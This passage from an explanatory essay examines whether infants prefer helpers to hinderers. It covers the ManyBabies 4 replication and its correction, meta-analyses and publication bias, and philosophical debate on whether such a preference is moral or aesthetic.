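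More interestingly, during the climber's failed attempts, before either of the other characters arrived, some babies looked from the climber to the top of the hill and back, as if following where it was trying to go. Babies who did this more often looked longer at the helper later (a correlation of 0.46), as did those who spent more total time looking at the hilltop (0.52). Nearly half the babies (16 of 34) never looked at the hilltop during the attempts. The 18 who did spent about 56 per cent of their looking time in the test on the helper, a small but reliable preference.

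Tan and Hamlin tested 21 such relationships and found four that were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. They had planned in advance to measure gaze shifts between climber and hilltop, and had expected a link, so this correlation deserves more trust than one picked out after testing all 21. The stronger correlation, for time spent looking at the hilltop, came from an analysis they added later.

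If the pattern is real, it explains why the group as a whole showed so little preference. Babies who don't understand that the climber wants to reach the top have no reason to see a push toward it as help, and perhaps half of five-month-olds don't yet understand this. The preference would then depend on understanding the climber's goal, as it should if it reflects social evaluation rather than a taste for a shape.

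A baby who simply likes high places might also look at the hilltop and then favour the character that moves upward. Tan and Hamlin reply that such a baby should also look longer at the helper while it pushes upward, and that this looking did not predict preference (the correlation was 0.17). With 34 babies, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the reply weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. Tan and Hamlin also allow that looking at the hilltop may just be a way of gathering information that later helps a baby understand the goal. In that case the hilltop looks would still matter, but as a sign that a baby is good at picking out what is relevant.

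The babies' pupils were also smaller as the hinderer left the scene than as the helper did. Pupil size tracks arousal, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. Tan and Hamlin tentatively suggest that the babies briefly disengaged.

Brain responses might avoid the question of what a look means. Researchers place electrodes on the baby's scalp and average the electrical response to many showings of the same picture. Tan and Hamlin cite a 2015 study in which six-month-olds watched the hill story and then saw the helper and hinderer repeatedly. Their responses to the two characters differed in the P400, a component that researchers associate with perceiving social things. In work presented at a 2025 conference, another team used the box show and found a larger P400 for hinderers than for helpers, but no difference in the Nc, a component associated with attention.

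This is useful evidence against the idea that one character merely grabs a baby's attention more than the other. But it depends on the P400 being a good marker of social perception, and even a perfect marker would show only that babies process the two characters differently as social beings, not that they think better of one of them. The 2025 team also looked for signs of approach or avoidance while the babies watched the helping and hindering, and found no difference, which counts somewhat against reading the P400 result as a sign of liking and disliking.

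### Can looking bear moral words?

Some critics object to the words researchers use to describe infants' looking. In *An analysis of the conceptual foundations of the infant preferential looking paradigm* (2014), Tafreshi, Thompson and Racine compare how researchers use words such as "expectation", "surprise", "preference", "belief" and "moral judgement" with everyday usage. They conclude that researchers are overzealous when they apply belief and morality to looking. They criticise the core knowledge account, which holds that infants start life with specialised systems for understanding objects, numbers, agents and, in some versions, morality.

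The objection is stronger for "moral judgement" than for "expects" or "prefers". People say that a dog expects a walk or prefers one bowl to another without meaning anything very elaborate. A moral judgement ordinarily implies that the judge could be wrong, could apply the same standard to a different person, and thinks others ought to agree, and looking at something for a few extra seconds involves none of this.

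Defenders of the method have a good answer to anyone who denies that infants have expectations. Such a person must explain why infants look long at the vanishing tall rabbit and stop doing so once they have seen that there are two rabbits. The published reply on morality is less direct. Surian and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks only explicit judgements, justifications and protests can reveal a sense of obligation must still explain how toddlers learn what words like "fair" and "should" mean. If infants already had a rough concept of justice, they could attach the new words to it quickly.

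That shows why it would be convenient for infants to have the concept, but not that they have it, because toddlers might instead build the concept while they learn the words, from the occasions on which adults use them. The reply does expose a weakness in the appeal to ordinary language, though. If only speech can reveal a moral concept, no experiment on a preverbal agent could ever find one, and the question of when morality begins would be settled by definition.

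Looking times best support the weakest claim, that infants can tell the helper and hinderer apart. A reliable difference in either direction shows this, whatever the reason for it. Side-by-side tests can also support a preference when reaching tests give the same result. If that preference appears only when there is an agent to help, and mainly in babies who follow the agent's goal, it is some evidence of social evaluation. Longer looking at an unexpected event is evidence about what babies think others will do. To use it as evidence of a norm, researchers would have to show that infants hold others to a standard even after they stop expecting them to meet it.

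## Does the preference hold up when other laboratories repeat the test?

Babies in Hamlin's laboratory have reached for the helper after many different puppet shows. Babies tested elsewhere have done so less reliably, and in the largest test to date, which Hamlin helped to run, the babies showed no preference.

### The early repeats

Salvadori and colleagues ran two studies of the box show with nine-month-olds. In the first, which followed the original as closely as they could, 62.5 per cent of the babies chose the helper. In the second, they made small changes on advice from Hamlin's group, and the share fell to 50 per cent. Neither share differed reliably from an even split. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), who also took Hamlin's advice, showed an animated hill story to 32 infants of about fifteen months, and 16 reached for the helper.

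For their meta-analysis, *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian (2018) collected three unpublished studies that found no preference for helpers, two of them Hamlin's own. They also list a published study by Cowell and Decety (2015) that found no preference among 54 children, although the long sessions of brain recording may have tired or distracted them.

Some tests did find the preference. Scola and colleagues found in 2015 that young children preferred a character that gave to one that took. Kasperbauer's seven-month-olds all reached for the helper, though the eight-month-olds split almost evenly. An online atlas of replications is less complete and more discouraging. It lists only two repeats of the 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, and marks both as failures.

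### What a small study can miss

A failed repeat is weak evidence against a preference if the study was too small to detect one reliably. If 64 per cent of infants prefer the helper, a study of 16 infants, the most common size in this field, will often miss that preference. At least thirteen infants must choose the helper for a two-sided test to reach the usual threshold for significance. By the binomial formula, the probability is 7.9 per cent for exactly thirteen choices, 3.0 per cent for fourteen, and 0.8 per cent for fifteen and sixteen together, so the study would detect the preference about 12 per cent of the time.

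| Infants choosing | Helper choices needed | Chance of success if 64% prefer the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 14% |
| 16 | 13 | 12% |
| 24 | 18 | 18% |
| 32 | 23 | 23% |
| 100 | 61 | 77% |
| 302 | 169 | over 99% |

(A study of 16 does slightly worse than a study of 12 because infants come in whole numbers, and thirteen out of sixteen is a stricter test than ten out of twelve.)

If 64 per cent is the true figure, about seven in eight studies of 16 infants should fail to detect the preference. The early failures are roughly what one would expect, and they do little to show that infants have no preference. A result as low as the 16 out of 32 that Schlingloff and colleagues found would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. Their result does rule out, at least for their animation, the older benchmark of 83 per cent from Hamlin's three shows, because a true share that high would produce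 a result so low only about twice in a hundred thousand studies.

The large number of successes is harder to explain. One possible cause is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published while negative ones are not. If the true share of infants choosing the helper were 64 per cent, and researchers published only those studies of 16 infants that reached significance, the average share in the published studies would be 84 per cent. Publication bias can therefore produce a benchmark like Hamlin's from a much weaker preference.

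Selective publication probably didn't raise the figure to 83 per cent by itself. That figure came from 215 infants, the equivalent of about thirteen experiments with 16 infants each. If the true share preferring the helper were 64 per cent, researchers would need to run more than a hundred such experiments to get thirteen significant results, and then discard most of them. Nobody has suggested that this happened. Either babies in Hamlin's laboratory preferred the helper more than 64 per cent of the time, or something besides selective publication raised the figure.

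### Thirty-seven laboratories, one show

ManyBabies is a network of infant laboratories that jointly repeat well-known experiments. Its fourth project, ManyBabies 4, repeated the hill test, and Lucca and colleagues reported the outcome in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They preregistered the study, putting their design and planned analysis on record before collecting the data. This guards against researchers choosing the analysis after seeing the results or publishing only results they like, two common worries about small studies.

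Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, a range that covers both ages in the 2007 study. Lucca and colleagues excluded 451 infants and analysed the remaining 567. With only about fifteen infants each, none of the laboratories could have learned much alone.

Every infant watched standardised videos. The social condition was the hill test without the climber's bounce at the top, because critics had attributed the original result to the bounce. In the nonsocial condition, an inanimate object replaced the climber. The infants then chose between the two figures, as in the original test.

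The team predicted that 64 per cent of infants in the social condition would choose the helper, the same figure that Margoni and Surian had reached after correcting for publication bias. Only 49.34 per cent did (149 of 302). In the nonsocial condition, 55.85 per cent (148 of 265) chose the figure that had pushed the object up. Neither percentage differed reliably from one half, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. Infants chose the upward pusher slightly more often when there was nobody to help, which is the opposite of what a preference for helpers would produce.

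A non-significant result might only mean that the study was too small. To find out whether the data favour "no preference", researchers can use a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 1 means the data are equally probable under both, and a factor of 10 means they are ten times as probable under one as under the other.

The strength of the evidence for no preference depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. A split of 149 out of 302 is about 700,000 times as probable if infants have no preference as it would be if 64 per cent of them preferred the helper. The factor is almost 100 if the rival is a preference of 58 per cent, but only 1.5, which is very weak evidence, if it is 52 per cent. If one has no particular rival in mind and treats every possible share as equally likely beforehand, the factor is about 14 in favour of no preference.

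So ManyBabies 4 is overwhelming evidence against the predicted preference in this show, and strong evidence against a preference of 58 per cent. It can't exclude one of 52 per cent, where chance is 50. But a preference that slight would be of no practical use in an experiment with 16 babies, and it would hardly support the idea that nearly all infants are born able to judge how others behave.

### The habituated babies and the 2025 correction

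Perhaps many of the babies hadn't watched closely enough to know who had done what. Habituation is a rough check, because a baby who has lost interest in the videos has presumably taken them in. In the original paper, Lucca and colleagues wrote that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the helper, or the upward pusher, than infants who did not (53.29 per cent against 49.21 per cent). This seemed to be slight evidence for the preference.

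Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* that they had misinterpreted a coefficient in their statistical model. They had coded the social condition as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0, so the coefficient for habituation described its effect only among babies in the nonsocial condition, who saw an inanimate object. They had reported it as the effect for all the babies.

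When the two conditions are coded symmetrically, as 0.5 and −0.5, the effect is no longer reliable. The coefficient drops from 0.70, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, to 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.63. The Bayes factor is 1.73 in favour of no effect, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

Lucca and colleagues say that the correction alters none of their conclusions. They are right, but it leaves defenders of the preference with somewhat less support. The corrected coefficient is the average of the effects in the two conditions, so if the effect is 0.70 with the inanimate object and the average is 0.20, the effect with the climber must be about −0.30. Babies who had habituated to the helping and hindering were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the helper. This derived figure is too uncertain to show that habituation reduces the preference, but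 it does not support the idea that babies who watched long enough preferred the helper.

### Why the babies may have split evenly

The simplest explanation is that infants of this age do not prefer helpers and the 2007 result was a false positive. That result was too lopsided to be luck alone, so anyone who rejects it needs to find a flaw in the experiment. For example, a feature of the display might have attracted babies for some other reason, or an adult in the room might have unintentionally cued them.

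Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may be weaker than earlier researchers thought, or may develop later. Later development would not support the original finding, which was about babies of six and ten months. It also fits poorly with the study by Schlingloff and colleagues, in which fifteen-month-olds split evenly between the helper and the hinderer.

Another possibility is that the display was poor. Michael Frank, a co-author of the replication, takes this possibility seriously in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), where he points out that the project used a single set of videos. If those videos were confusing, testing infants in 37 laboratories would only measure very precisely how babies respond to confusing videos. Frank cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues, who compared several multi-laboratory projects and found that results varied little between populations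 but a lot between procedures. In the first ManyBabies project, too, the testing method mattered more than where the babies came from. On this view, the spread of laboratories over five continents is less reassuring than it sounds, because the procedure, the factor most likely to change the result, was the same everywhere.

The ManyBabies 4 data cannot test this because the study used only one display. Only the habituation analysis is relevant, and it is indirect evidence. Frank does not find this alternative reassuring, because experts in the field, including Hamlin, worked together to design a display that would elicit the preference and did not succeed. If the preference is real, they do not know how to elicit it reliably.

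Some people have suggested that the videos ran too fast. This could matter because babies who miss the climber's failed attempts can't recognise the help, and Tan and Hamlin's five-month-olds needed twelve videos before they looked longer at the helper. Testing this would require showing slower and faster versions to different babies, which ManyBabies 4 did not do. There is also no sign that video in itself prevents infants from forming a preference, since Kanakogi's six-month-olds showed a clear one after watching animations on a screen.

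The exclusions are an easier worry to address. Lucca and colleagues excluded 44 per cent of the infants they tested, well above the roughly 25 per cent that Bloom calls typical. But if the two conditions lost babies at the same rate, about 82 per cent of the excluded babies would have had to prefer the helper for the exclusions to have hidden a true preference of 64 per cent. It is hard to see why babies who fussed or refused to choose would like helpers so much more than babies who completed the test. Tan (2024) had the opposite concern, that dropping babies who touch neither figure or both would make the preference look stronger than it is. In *Prosocial evaluation*, a meta-analysis that Tan published online as a write-up, the proportion of such babies did not predict the size of the preference across the published studies.

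A last suggestion is that the infants were unusual because many of them were born during or soon after the COVID-19 pandemic and had met fewer people than earlier babies had. ManyBabies 4 can't test this because it has no comparison group from before the pandemic. Recent studies in which infants did respond to helping are some evidence against it. *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, run over video calls, in which infants of fourteen and fifteen months distinguished helpers from hinderers when predicting whom each would help next. These infants were older, and the researchers measured looking rather than reaching, so this is a weak check on the pandemic idea.

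### What the pooled studies estimate

Margoni and Surian pooled 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, with 1,244 children between 4 and 32 months old. They counted only manual tasks, in which the child reached for a character or chose which one to help or reward. On average 68 per cent of the children favoured the prosocial character.

They found several signs that this average was too high. If studies are published regardless of their results, small ones should fall evenly on both sides of the average, because small samples produce both unusually high and unusually low results. Few of the published small studies had low results. A standard method called trim and fill estimates how many studies are missing and recomputes the average with them included. It estimated that eleven results were missing and lowered the average share to 64 per cent.

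The 24 studies of exactly 16 infants also looked suspicious. In eight of them, exactly twelve infants chose the helper, which is the smallest number that passes a one-sided test. Margoni and Surian infer that some results just below that line were never published. The inference is reasonable, but if 71 per cent of infants prefer the helper, as Margoni and Surian assumed for this check, about five of the 24 studies should land on twelve anyway. In their formal test, the results were more spread out than chance allows, but this would also happen if some shows worked better than others.

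Some shows seem to produce a stronger preference than others. When one character gave and another took, as in the ball show, 77 per cent of children chose the giver. After fair and unfair divisions, 69 per cent chose the fair character, and after helping and hindering, 63 per cent chose the helper. The hill test is the most famous, but it belongs to this last group, which showed the weakest effect.

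Infants also chose the prosocial character more often in studies by Hamlin's group, which produced 30 of the 61 results. The average was 71 per cent there and 64 per cent elsewhere. This gap was not quite reliable across all the studies, but it became reliable when Margoni and Surian excluded those on fairness, which Hamlin's group had not studied. Hamlin's group could be better at staging these shows, or something in its procedure could have nudged babies towards the helper.

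Tan added newer studies to the same collection and found a weaker preference. In manual tasks that pitted a prosocial character against an antisocial one, 58 per cent of infants chose the prosocial character. Tan calculated that a study would need 224 infants, many more than any in the collection had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. The pooled effect had also shrunk over the years, though it seems to have levelled off since 2018.

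Margoni and Tan then worked together on *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update that covers 181 results, three times as many as in 2018, and includes studies that measured how long infants looked at each character. The pooled share is again 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 61 to 68. This does not confirm the 64 per cent from 2018, because that figure was corrected for missing studies and the new one is the plain average. The new figure is also hard to reconcile with Tan's 58 per cent. The two estimates use different sets of studies, and the difference between them shows how much such figures depend on which studies are included.

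In the update, Margoni and Tan detected no publication bias. But they also found smaller preferences in studies that tested more infants. Publication bias creates this pattern, because a small study reaches significance only if its result is extreme. Another difference between the larger and smaller studies, such as the use of video, may explain it instead. Still, failing to detect bias is not strong evidence that there is none, particularly when this pattern is present.

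### How an average of 64 and a result of 49 can both be right

The 64 per cent figure is an average over many shows, several kinds of good and bad behaviour, and ages from birth to 32 months, while the 49 per cent figure comes from one show at one stage of infancy. They can both be correct, because most toddlers could prefer a puppet that returns a ball even if babies have no preference after watching one particular video of a hill.

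One large study that fails to find the preference also does little to change the pooled average. When results vary between studies by more than chance, analysts usually assume that each study has its own true effect, and they estimate the average of those effects. A very large study then gives a precise estimate of its own effect but little information about the others. With the amount of variation that Margoni and Surian found in 2018, a study of 302 infants would count only about twice as much as a study of 16, compared with about 22 times as much if all the studies had the same true effect. Dozens of small studies can therefore easily outweigh ManyBabies 4, and if publication bias has inflated their results, the average will be inflated too.

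Which figure deserves more trust depends on the question. Babies of six to ten months almost certainly don't prefer the helper after watching a video of the hill test, and averaging results from other shows can't change that. The meta-analyses have broader evidence on whether infants *ever* prefer those who treat others well, but that evidence is more vulnerable to bias.

The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is that live shows work better than videos. Tan found larger preferences after live shows, and the updated meta-analysis also found a reliable difference, though in 2018 the difference was not statistically significant. Live puppets and wooden blocks may hold a baby's attention better, or may seem more like the objects the baby then chooses between. But the studies were not randomly assigned to use live shows or videos. Hamlin's group, which found the largest preferences,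 mostly used live shows, so the apparent advantage of live shows could be an effect of the laboratory.

*The Study of Early Social Evaluation*, a reply to the failed replications, argues that critics have focused too narrowly on one test. Infants and toddlers also respond to physical harm, unequal sharing, comforting, imitation and dominance, and not only by reaching. This is a good reason to doubt that ManyBabies 4 has settled the subject, but it is a weaker defence of the preference itself. Many of the other findings also come from small studies, and we can't know which would hold up until they are repeated on a large scale. Infants may also be able to tell helping from hindering, and even predict what helpers will do, without liking helpers any better.

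### What Hamlin has said since

Hamlin had more to lose from ManyBabies 4 than anyone else involved, but stayed with it to the end. Frank praised this as "true scientific bravery" because the result cast doubt on some of Hamlin's earlier work.

Hamlin has not given up on the idea of early social evaluation. In 2025 Hamlin and three colleagues reported that five-day-old babies attend more to helping than to hindering. In *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discussed how to reconcile that result with the failure of ManyBabies 4 to replicate the preference for helpers. Hamlin also said that classic findings had recently become hard to repeat in the laboratory, though not online. Hamlin and the hosts wondered whether this problem was limited to one laboratory or affected the whole field.

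Because the original researcher is having trouble too, the failures can't be explained by other teams' lack of skill, which defenders of a finding often blame. If the babies themselves had changed, because of the pandemic or anything else, the change should show up online as well as in the laboratory. The contrast with online testing is hard to interpret, however, because the measure changes along with the setting. Babies at home can't reach through a screen for a puppet, so researchers who test them online measure looking, as Hamlin did with the eleven-month-olds who watched the rabbits. Babies may be more at ease at home, or a preference that shows up in where they look may never have been strong enough to decide what they reach for.

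## What would make a preference moral rather than aesthetic?

Even if every laboratory found that babies reach for the helper, we still wouldn't know whether they approve of helping or just enjoy watching it. The babies have nothing to gain from either figure, but that doesn't make their preference moral, since people also have nothing to gain from most of what they find beautiful. One of the first philosophers to argue for a moral sense modelled it on the sense of beauty.

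### Beauty and virtue

Francis Hutcheson, a Scottish philosopher, begins *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) with beauty. A fine building pleases people at once, before they have thought about what it is for, and Hutcheson takes this as a reason to speak of a *sense* of beauty, since it works like sight or taste. No reward can change what people perceive through this sense. A person offered the whole world might call an ugly object beautiful, but it would look as ugly as before. Hutcheson also notes that children are fond of regular figures in their play, even though these are no more useful to them than pebbles.

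The same argument applies to virtue. People love a generous person in a distant country or a past age, who can do nothing for them. A bribe may get someone to wrong an orphan, but it can't make them approve of it, just as a doctor can persuade a patient to swallow a foul medicine without making it taste better.

A lack of self-interest can't distinguish a moral response from an aesthetic one, because a baby who reaches for the triangle for its pleasing shape has no more to gain than one who reaches for it because it was kind.

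For Hutcheson, a preference is moral when it comes from the moral sense, which responds to the kind motives of rational agents. We feel differently about two people who do us the same favour, one out of love and the other under compulsion. We also resent a neighbour's blow more than the same injury from a falling tile. Hutcheson also compares skilled refugees, who bring their trades to his own country and make almost everyone richer, with Dutch town leaders, who resist a tyrant and found a republic that becomes a commercial rival. People in his country admire the Dutch leaders more, although the refugees did them more good.

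The tile example is weaker than it looks, because Hutcheson measures self-interest only by the harm someone has already suffered. A self-interested person also thinks about the future, and a neighbour who has struck once may strike again. The Dutch leaders are a better example, because the people who admire them lose by their success.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, also thought that moral approval is a pleasure, but a different kind from others, as the pleasure of music differs from that of wine. For Hume the feeling is moral only when we consider a character "without reference to our particular interest", as when we respect an enemy's good qualities. Later in the *Treatise*, in *Of the other virtues and vices*, he says that feelings also fade with distance, and that people correct for this by adopting "steady and general points of view". A loyal servant may inspire more warmth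 than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but nobody concludes that the servant is more praiseworthy. Hume adds that people correct their sense of beauty in the same way, since they don't think a face less beautiful when it is twenty paces away, so impartiality isn't unique to morality either.

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that someone can judge a palace beautiful without caring whether it exists, but that taking pleasure in what is good includes wanting it to exist. He says moral judgements are not based on such an interest but produce one, and that having a moral frame of mind means recognising a command. A person can also have taste in moral matters, but such taste "only plays with the objects of delight".

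Kant's idea of beauty is too narrow to cover infants' preferences. A baby who reaches for a yellow block presumably wants the block, and Kant would call that a liking for the agreeable, not the beautiful. From here on, *taste* means any liking for how something looks, sounds or moves, whether or not the baby wants to hold it.

### Marks of a moral response

A baby could reach for the helper out of self-interest or affiliation, as well as taste, without any moral response. Self-interest would lead it to choose whoever is likely to benefit it, and affiliation would lead it to choose someone who seems friendly, familiar or similar to it. Philosophers' and psychologists' accounts of morality suggest several marks of a moral response, each of which excludes some of these motives but not others.

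Moral approval is about conduct, so it should depend on what a figure does to another, regardless of how the figure looks or moves. Suppose the climber wanted to go down the hill. Pushing it up would then hinder it, and a baby who merely liked upward movement would reveal this by still preferring the figure that pushed it up.

A moral preference should also depend on intention. Hume held that an action has merit only as a sign of the motive behind it, and most people think better of someone who meant to help than of someone who helped by accident. An aesthetic preference can't produce this difference if the two movements look alike. Self-interest and affiliation can still produce it, because someone who helps deliberately is more likely to help in the future and seems friendlier.

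Dahl and Killen (2018) point out in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy and Early Childhood* that people condemn helping someone cheat or steal. A moral response should therefore take account of what someone deserves for their actions. Babies might show this by preferring a figure that blocks a bully. But self-interest would also explain this preference, because bullies are dangerous, and so would affiliation, because a baby who dislikes the bully may like its opponents.

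Whether babies respond to need is a cleaner test of moral preference than whether they respond to what someone deserves. If one character gives a toy to a puppet that has none and another gives a toy to a puppet that has plenty, the two givers are equally friendly, so friendliness can't explain a preference for the first. Sympathy for the puppet with no toys might explain it, but Hume thought moral approval comes from this kind of sympathy, so that explanation hardly competes with a moral one. Self-interest is harder to rule out, because babies are always in need themselves and might prefer a giver who helps the needy.

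A moral response to helping should also not depend on who gets the help. Self-interest and affiliation predict a weaker response when the beneficiary is an outsider, but an aesthetic preference does not, because the movement looks the same whoever benefits. Failing this test is only weak evidence against a moral sense, however, because people who have one can fail it too. Hume admitted that people's feelings often lag behind their impartial judgements. Lucca, Hamlin and Sommerville (2019), in *Early Moral Cognition and Behavior*, describe a study in which children reported minor offences by anyone, but were less willing to report a serious offence by a member of their own group.

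Kant's command suggests another mark of a moral preference. People who disapprove morally think the offender ought to have acted differently, and they are often ready to stop or punish the offender. People argue about taste too, but they don't punish a painter for an ugly picture. They do punish out of self-interest or affiliation, when the offender is a threat or has hurt a friend, so a good test would use a victim who is a stranger to the baby and an offender whom the baby won't meet again.

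A moral preference may also persist when acting on it means giving something up. A sacrifice can rule out self-interest if it is greater than anything the chooser could hope to get back later. It doesn't rule out taste or affiliation, because people give up convenience for beauty, as Hutcheson observed, and make sacrifices for friends. People who abandon a preference when the sacrifice is large may still have had a moral response, since someone who takes a bribe to wrong an orphan may still disapprove of the wrong. The test needs no words, so researchers can also use it with animals and artificial agents.

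| Mark of a moral response | Rival motives that predict the same | Rival motives that predict otherwise | A wordless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows conduct, not appearance | Self-interest, affiliation | Taste | Keep the upward push, but make the climber want to go down |
| Changes with intention | Self-interest, affiliation | Taste | Two characters help in the same way, one on purpose and one by accident |
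| Changes with desert | Self-interest, affiliation | Taste | One character blocks a bully, another blocks a helper |
| Changes with need | Self-interest | Taste, affiliation | One character gives to a puppet with nothing, another to a puppet with plenty |
| Holds whoever is affected | Taste | Self-interest, affiliation | The puppet that gets help likes a food that the baby refuses |
| Carries a demand or a readiness to sanction | Self-interest, affiliation | Taste | The baby can stop or penalise a character that wronged a stranger |
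| Persists at a cost | Taste, affiliation | Self-interest | The hinderer offers the baby a bigger treat than the helper does |

No single test excludes all three rivals, so a moral interpretation needs a combination of tests, such as one for sensitivity to intention and one for impartiality. Ideally, the same babies would show both in the same experiment. If babies in one study respond to intention and babies in another are impartial, self-interest could explain the first result and taste could explain the second.

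Hutcheson's comparison of the refugees and the Dutch leaders combines several marks of a moral preference, and researchers could stage it with puppets. One puppet deliberately returns a stranger's ball, and in doing so knocks away a toy that was rolling towards the baby. Another puppet, with no interest in anyone, accidentally knocks a toy into the baby's reach. If babies preferred the puppet that returned the ball, self-interest couldn't explain it, and affiliation would be an unlikely explanation if the stranger were unlike the baby. Researchers would still have to match the puppets' movements to rule out an aesthetic preference. Plenty of adults might fail this test, so only a positive result would be very informative.

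### Can a kind act simply be beautiful?

A preference may be both moral and aesthetic. Hume wrote that no spectacle is "so fair and beautiful as a noble and generous action", and Hutcheson thought that kind acts strike people as beautiful. If so, a baby who finds helping beautiful may already be having a moral response.

Whether an infant's preference for helpers is moral or aesthetic depends on what the infant likes about the scene. If it likes seeing a disc go up a slope, an inert disc should please it as much as a climber does. If it likes the helping, its pleasure should fade when the push is accidental or when the climber wants to go down. A pleasure that changes in these ways is a response to how one individual treats another, even if it can also be called a sense of beauty. The only aesthetic explanation that competes with the moral one is a taste for looks and movements.

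This answer leaves one difficult case, a theatregoer who weeps at a generous act on stage, can tell it from a calculating one, doesn't mind which character benefits, and would never help anyone outside the theatre. Hutcheson and Hume would call this moral approval, since they use people's feelings about fictional characters as examples of it. Kant would call it mere taste. Babies could turn out to be like the theatregoer, sensitive to intention and need but not inclined to demand anything of anyone.

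### Strict and loose definitions

Developmental psychologists disagree in much the same way as these philosophers. Dahl and Killen define morality strictly, as norms about how people ought to treat each other, and trace this definition to modern philosophers in Kant's tradition. According to Killen and Smetana (2015), researchers who study moral judgement mainly take their definition of morality from philosophers who think of it in terms of duties.

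On this strict definition, infants' preferences are not moral. Someone who chooses tea over coffee doesn't think anything is wrong with coffee, and Dahl and Killen argue that a baby who chooses one puppet over another need not think the other is bad. They add that infants also choose puppets for non-moral reasons, such as a shared taste in food. The 2007 experiments with the neutral block partly answer the first objection, since they suggest that infants dislike the hinderer. But infants could dislike the hinderer without judging that it has done wrong.

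To find out whether a child makes that judgement, researchers ask whether an act would still be wrong if a parent or teacher allowed it. This test draws on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Most children say that harming others would still be wrong, but Dahl and Killen report that they think authorities can change rules about dress or how to address people.

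Turiel's test is hard to do without words because a taste, like a moral judgment, would persist even if someone in charge allowed the act. As Hutcheson pointed out, nobody can make an ugly thing beautiful by ordering people to like it. So if a puppet in charge signalled that hindering was allowed and babies still avoided the hinderer, they might be showing only a taste. In Turiel's test, the children have already said that the act is *wrong*, and the question about authority only shows what kind of wrong they mean. Without that word, the experiment could show only a dislike that authority can't change, which could be no more moral than a dislike of a colour.

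Other researchers use the word "moral" more loosely. *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* credits infants with moral evaluation. Lucca, Hamlin and Sommerville write in an editorial that infants "may attribute moral 'traits' to others", because fourteen-month-olds expect a character who was helpful earlier to share fairly later. The editorial introduces a collection that includes Dahl and Killen's paper, and in it they praise Dahl and Killen's definition as comprehensive. Under that definition, though, an expectation about how a character will behave is not a moral judgement.

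The looser usage can mislead, because readers told that babies make moral evaluations may well imagine something much closer to a preschooler's judgement than the evidence supports. But the strict definition isn't neutral. Dahl and Srinivasan acknowledge that theories differ over whether to call concerns with loyalty, authority and purity moral or conventional. The strict definition also puts judgement ahead of feeling, whereas Hume thought that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Dahl and Killen insist that researchers should give a definition, but not that theirs is the only possible one.

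In experiments on babies, it is more useful to say which features of a moral preference have been shown than to argue about whether to call the preference moral. A loose definition may require only that the preference depend on how someone acts and what they intend, while a strict one also requires signs of a demand, which are much harder to find in a baby that can't speak.

### Morgan's canon

Animals, like infants, can't explain themselves. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first done this by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, although the behavior looked like reasoning.

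Applied to infants, Morgan's canon favours explaining their choices by a taste for bouncing rather than a liking for helpers, and by a liking for helpers rather than a moral judgement. The canon is a useful reminder to run controls, but Simon Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that it is a bad guide to what one should believe. Some psychologists accept the lower explanation whenever the evidence fits both equally well, when the sensible response would be to suspend judgement. Others only refuse to accept the higher explanation until they have excluded every lower one. This is more cautious, but researchers can almost never exclude every alternative, and the rule guards only against the mistake of giving animals too much credit, not the mistake of giving them too little. During the decades Karl von Frisch spent working out how honeybees tell each other where to find food, a simpler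 explanation was available, that bees just follow the scent of those returning to the hive. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had accepted it, the bees' dance language might have remained undiscovered.

Psychologists often defend Morgan's canon on the grounds that the simplest explanation is best, but it isn't always clear which explanation is simplest. According to *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* (2022), Morgan wanted to *prevent* simple explanations. When a dog that has chewed a shoe avoids its owner's eyes, the simplest explanation is that it has the kind of knowledge a person would have. It is also unclear which explanation of the infant studies is simplest. A critic can explain the hill show by a taste for bouncing, the ball show by a taste for rolling balls and the attack scene by a taste for anything that prevents a collision. Each taste is simpler than a liking for helpers, but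 the critic needs a different one for each show, while a liking for helpers explains all three. How much this matters depends on whether the preferences are real, which the failed replications put in doubt.

There is also no reason to assume by default that one moral sense lasts from infancy to adulthood. Someone might argue that this is simpler than supposing that an early imitation gives way to the real thing, but an earlier ability need not be an early form of a later one. Children crawl before they walk, for example, but walking is not an improved form of crawling.

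Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend the canon in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, where they say philosophers have been wrong to dismiss Morgan's own argument for it. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* suggests a more limited use, in which researchers first rule out explanations based on simple abilities they already know the species has. This suits infants well, because we already know that babies find some sights more attractive than others. It makes sense to test whether such tastes explain their preference for helpers before crediting them with anything more.

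Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism. Researchers should not accept any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favors it over the alternatives. In the 2007 hill show, a preference for bouncing predicts the babies' choices just as well as a preference for helpers does, so those choices alone don't justify accepting either explanation. To choose between them, researchers have to vary the bouncing and the helping separately.

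## Could infants be choosing by shape, face or movement?

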